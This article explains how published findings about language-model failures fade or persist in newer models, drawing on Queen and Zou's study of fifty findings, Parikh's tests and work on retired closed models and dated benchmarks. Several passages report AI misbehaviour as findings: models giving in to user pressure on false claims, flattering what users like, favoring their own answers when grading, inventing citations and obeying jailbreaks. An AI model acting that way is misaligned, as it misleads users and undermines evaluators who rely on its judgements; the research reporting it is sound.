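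Take the finding by Walters and Wilder that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so this finding expires when the trend line falls to 11%. Suppose the line starts at 33% for models released in July 2024 and drops by 1.1 percentage points a month. (These two numbers are invented.) By September 2026, 26 months later, it has reached

33 − 26 × 1.1 = 4.4%

and *e* is 4.4/55, or 0.08, so the finding has expired. The line passed 11% after 20 months, in March 2026, and the time from the paper's publication to that date is the finding's shelf life.

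The line follows release dates, so "expired in March 2026" refers to models released around then. Someone still using a model from 2024 may see the old failure as often as before.

### What faded and what lasted

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, arithmetic in bases other than ten, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
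| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, joining two facts, following instructions over several turns, some social biases, inventing names of software packages, obeying jailbreaks |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring one's own answers, praising what the user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the expired findings were about tasks that older models couldn't do. Several of the weakened findings, such as the reversal curse, have causes in how the models are built or trained, and those causes remain.

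Most of the findings that lasted concern preferences and judgements, but only three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers or raters persisted or strengthened. AI judges' preference for longer answers, for instance, has weakened. Findings about sycophancy and deception expired about as often as those about reasoning, at six of eleven compared with five of nine.

One of the expired findings was that models prefer abstracts written by AI to those written by people. The trend line has since crossed zero, so newer models tend to have the opposite bias and prefer abstracts written by people.

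The three findings that grew stronger in newer models all involve choices that training may do little to correct. A language model grading answers tends to favor its own, which matters because researchers increasingly use models as graders. A model's praise for a piece of work depends on whether the user likes it. A model asked for a random number picks some numbers far more often than others.

Parikh found something similar with words. Of 44 models asked to pick any word, 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. When the models had to name a tree, 94% of the answers were "oak". Within the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok families, later models gave more conventional answers, although the newest flagship models partly reversed this. A plausible cause is that training on rewards pushes a model towards whichever answer scores best, which makes it bad at choosing at random.

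### Why famous failures may fade faster

Queen and Zou chose frequently cited findings, which developers presumably read about too. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". A failure that hardly anyone has noticed may last longer, so 44% is probably too high for published findings in general.

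Striking results also attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck. If a paper happened to use an unusually bad prompt, the effect would shrink in any repetition, even on the same model. Queen and Zou's study includes reproduction checks, which should help, but nobody can rerun an experiment on a model its developer has shut down.

Fifty findings is also a small number. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of expired findings could easily be from 30% to 58%. Each topic has only about ten findings, so the differences between topics are a rough guide.

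Another worry is that developers have trained models on the published questions. Queen and Zou reused the original tests, some of which have been online for years. Parikh's tests also use fixed public prompts, so Parikh recommends adding new ones.

How much this matters depends on the test. Anyone can generate new sums in base nine, so memorizing a few published ones helps little, and a model that now gets such sums right has probably learned the method. Counting letters is a more doubtful case, because leading models could answer the strawberry question by late 2025 but still miscounted letters in made-up words. Writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores on the old and new ones would be a direct check.

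### What the trend line hides

Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire while some models still show the effect strongly. Suppose five models come out in the same month, and four never invent a citation while the fifth invents 40% of its citations. The average is 8%, below the 11% limit, but the fifth model is almost as bad as GPT-3.5 was. In Queen and Zou's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, but some other models still did.

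The limit is also relative to the original effect, so a finding about fake references can count as expired even if one reference in ten is still fake. Stephen Turner, who writes about data science and biology, comments in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) that any rate above zero is too high. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 citations of works that don't exist. The newest models could still have very low rates, since people used older ones that year and even a low rate produces many fakes when enough people use AI to write.

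A trend over release dates doesn't show what caused the change. Parikh notes of similar comparisons that newer models may also be larger, come from a more expensive product line or have been trained differently. If a developer's next release is a small, cheap model, an old failure could return.

### An old test may measure something else

A model's response to a fixed prompt can change even when its abilities don't. In 2023, Zou and two colleagues reported large changes in ChatGPT's behavior over time, and many readers concluded that it was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that it had lost any ability. It had begun to respond differently to certain prompts, so users needed slightly different ones to get the same results. A newer model can also seem more capable when it only handles one prompt better.

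An old test may also measure something different when it is given to a newer model. A text that was very long for a model in 2023 may be short for one in 2026, so finding a fact in the middle of it no longer tests the model's limits. A reasoning model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might list actors in its chain of thought and recall each one's mother. A right answer would then show that the model can get around the reversal curse, not that it can recall the fact backwards.

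Other tests become unfair to newer models because their answers go out of date. The answer key for a 2021 question about who the British prime minister is lists Boris Johnson, so a model with up-to-date knowledge loses a point. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found outdated answers to a considerable share of the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge.

Whether newer models still give in to pressure can depend on the test. Queen and Zou class the habit of abandoning a correct answer when challenged as expired, but Tang and colleagues found that models from 2026 often agreed with a user who kept insisting on a false claim. Parikh used four-turn scenes in which, for example, a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 or begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, and those released since mid-2025 gave in 23%. If the older models'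 rate were the original effect, *e* would be 23/43, or about 0.53, well above the limit for expiry.

### Old models in new papers

Many findings are about old models by the time they are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* covers comparative studies from 2023 to 2026. The median age of the newest identifiable model in each publication was 474 days, or about 15.6 months, when the study was published, and the other models tested were often older. Someone who reads a typical paper a year after publication is reading about a model that came out more than two years earlier.

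In 2026, 97% of the publications whose model had an identifiable successor appeared after that successor's release, so hardly any of them described the newest model in its line. This doesn't mean that 97% of the findings were wrong, because a successor isn't necessarily better at the task in question.

Turner recommends posting results online before peer review. His example is a paper published in *PLOS One* in April 2026, which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Posting early would solve only part of the problem, because most of the delay came before peer review, while researchers were planning, testing and writing, or trying other journals. Among journal articles with usable dates, the tested model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another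 137 days. Of the articles published after the tested model's successor was released, 80.6% were also submitted after that release.

Some of these experiments are now impossible to repeat. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, went through 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. They found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, meaning one that runs only on a company's own service. By June 2026:

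- 14,723 of these papers (71.6%) used at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement or already retired.
- 7,067 (34.3%) used at least one version that its developer had shut down.
- 1,348 had lost every closed model they used.

These are minimum figures, because many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4". Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models, which did not fully reproduce any of them.

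Researchers can still run the same test on a newer model, as Queen and Zou did. But if the effect doesn't appear and the original model is no longer available, they may not be able to tell whether models have improved or the original result was a fluke. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models whose parameters anyone can download and keeping a copy.

### Reading a claim that models can't do something

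In September 2026, University of Arizona News published an article headed *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. Its summary refers to "intrinsic limitations". The study tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which had been replaced long before the article appeared. On its own, the study is evidence only about models from 2022 to 2024. Tang and colleagues and Parikh tested newer models and found that many still give in to pressure, so the headline is partly right about the models of 2026.

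A failure can be common to many language models without being intrinsic to them. Ehud Reiter, a researcher in language generation, argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (Reiter, 2026) that old results remain valuable when several obsolete models fail in the same way, since this may point to a fundamental limitation. Shared failures are a reasonable place to start looking for such limitations, but many models once had trouble counting letters, and Queen and Zou found that this problem had largely faded. A shared failure is more likely to last if researchers can explain it by something that newer models still have in common, such as being trained to predict text in one direction.

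Anyone who needs to know whether a current model can do a particular job can often test it. Parikh's conversational tests cost a median of three cents per model, though a test that short can easily miss a rare failure.
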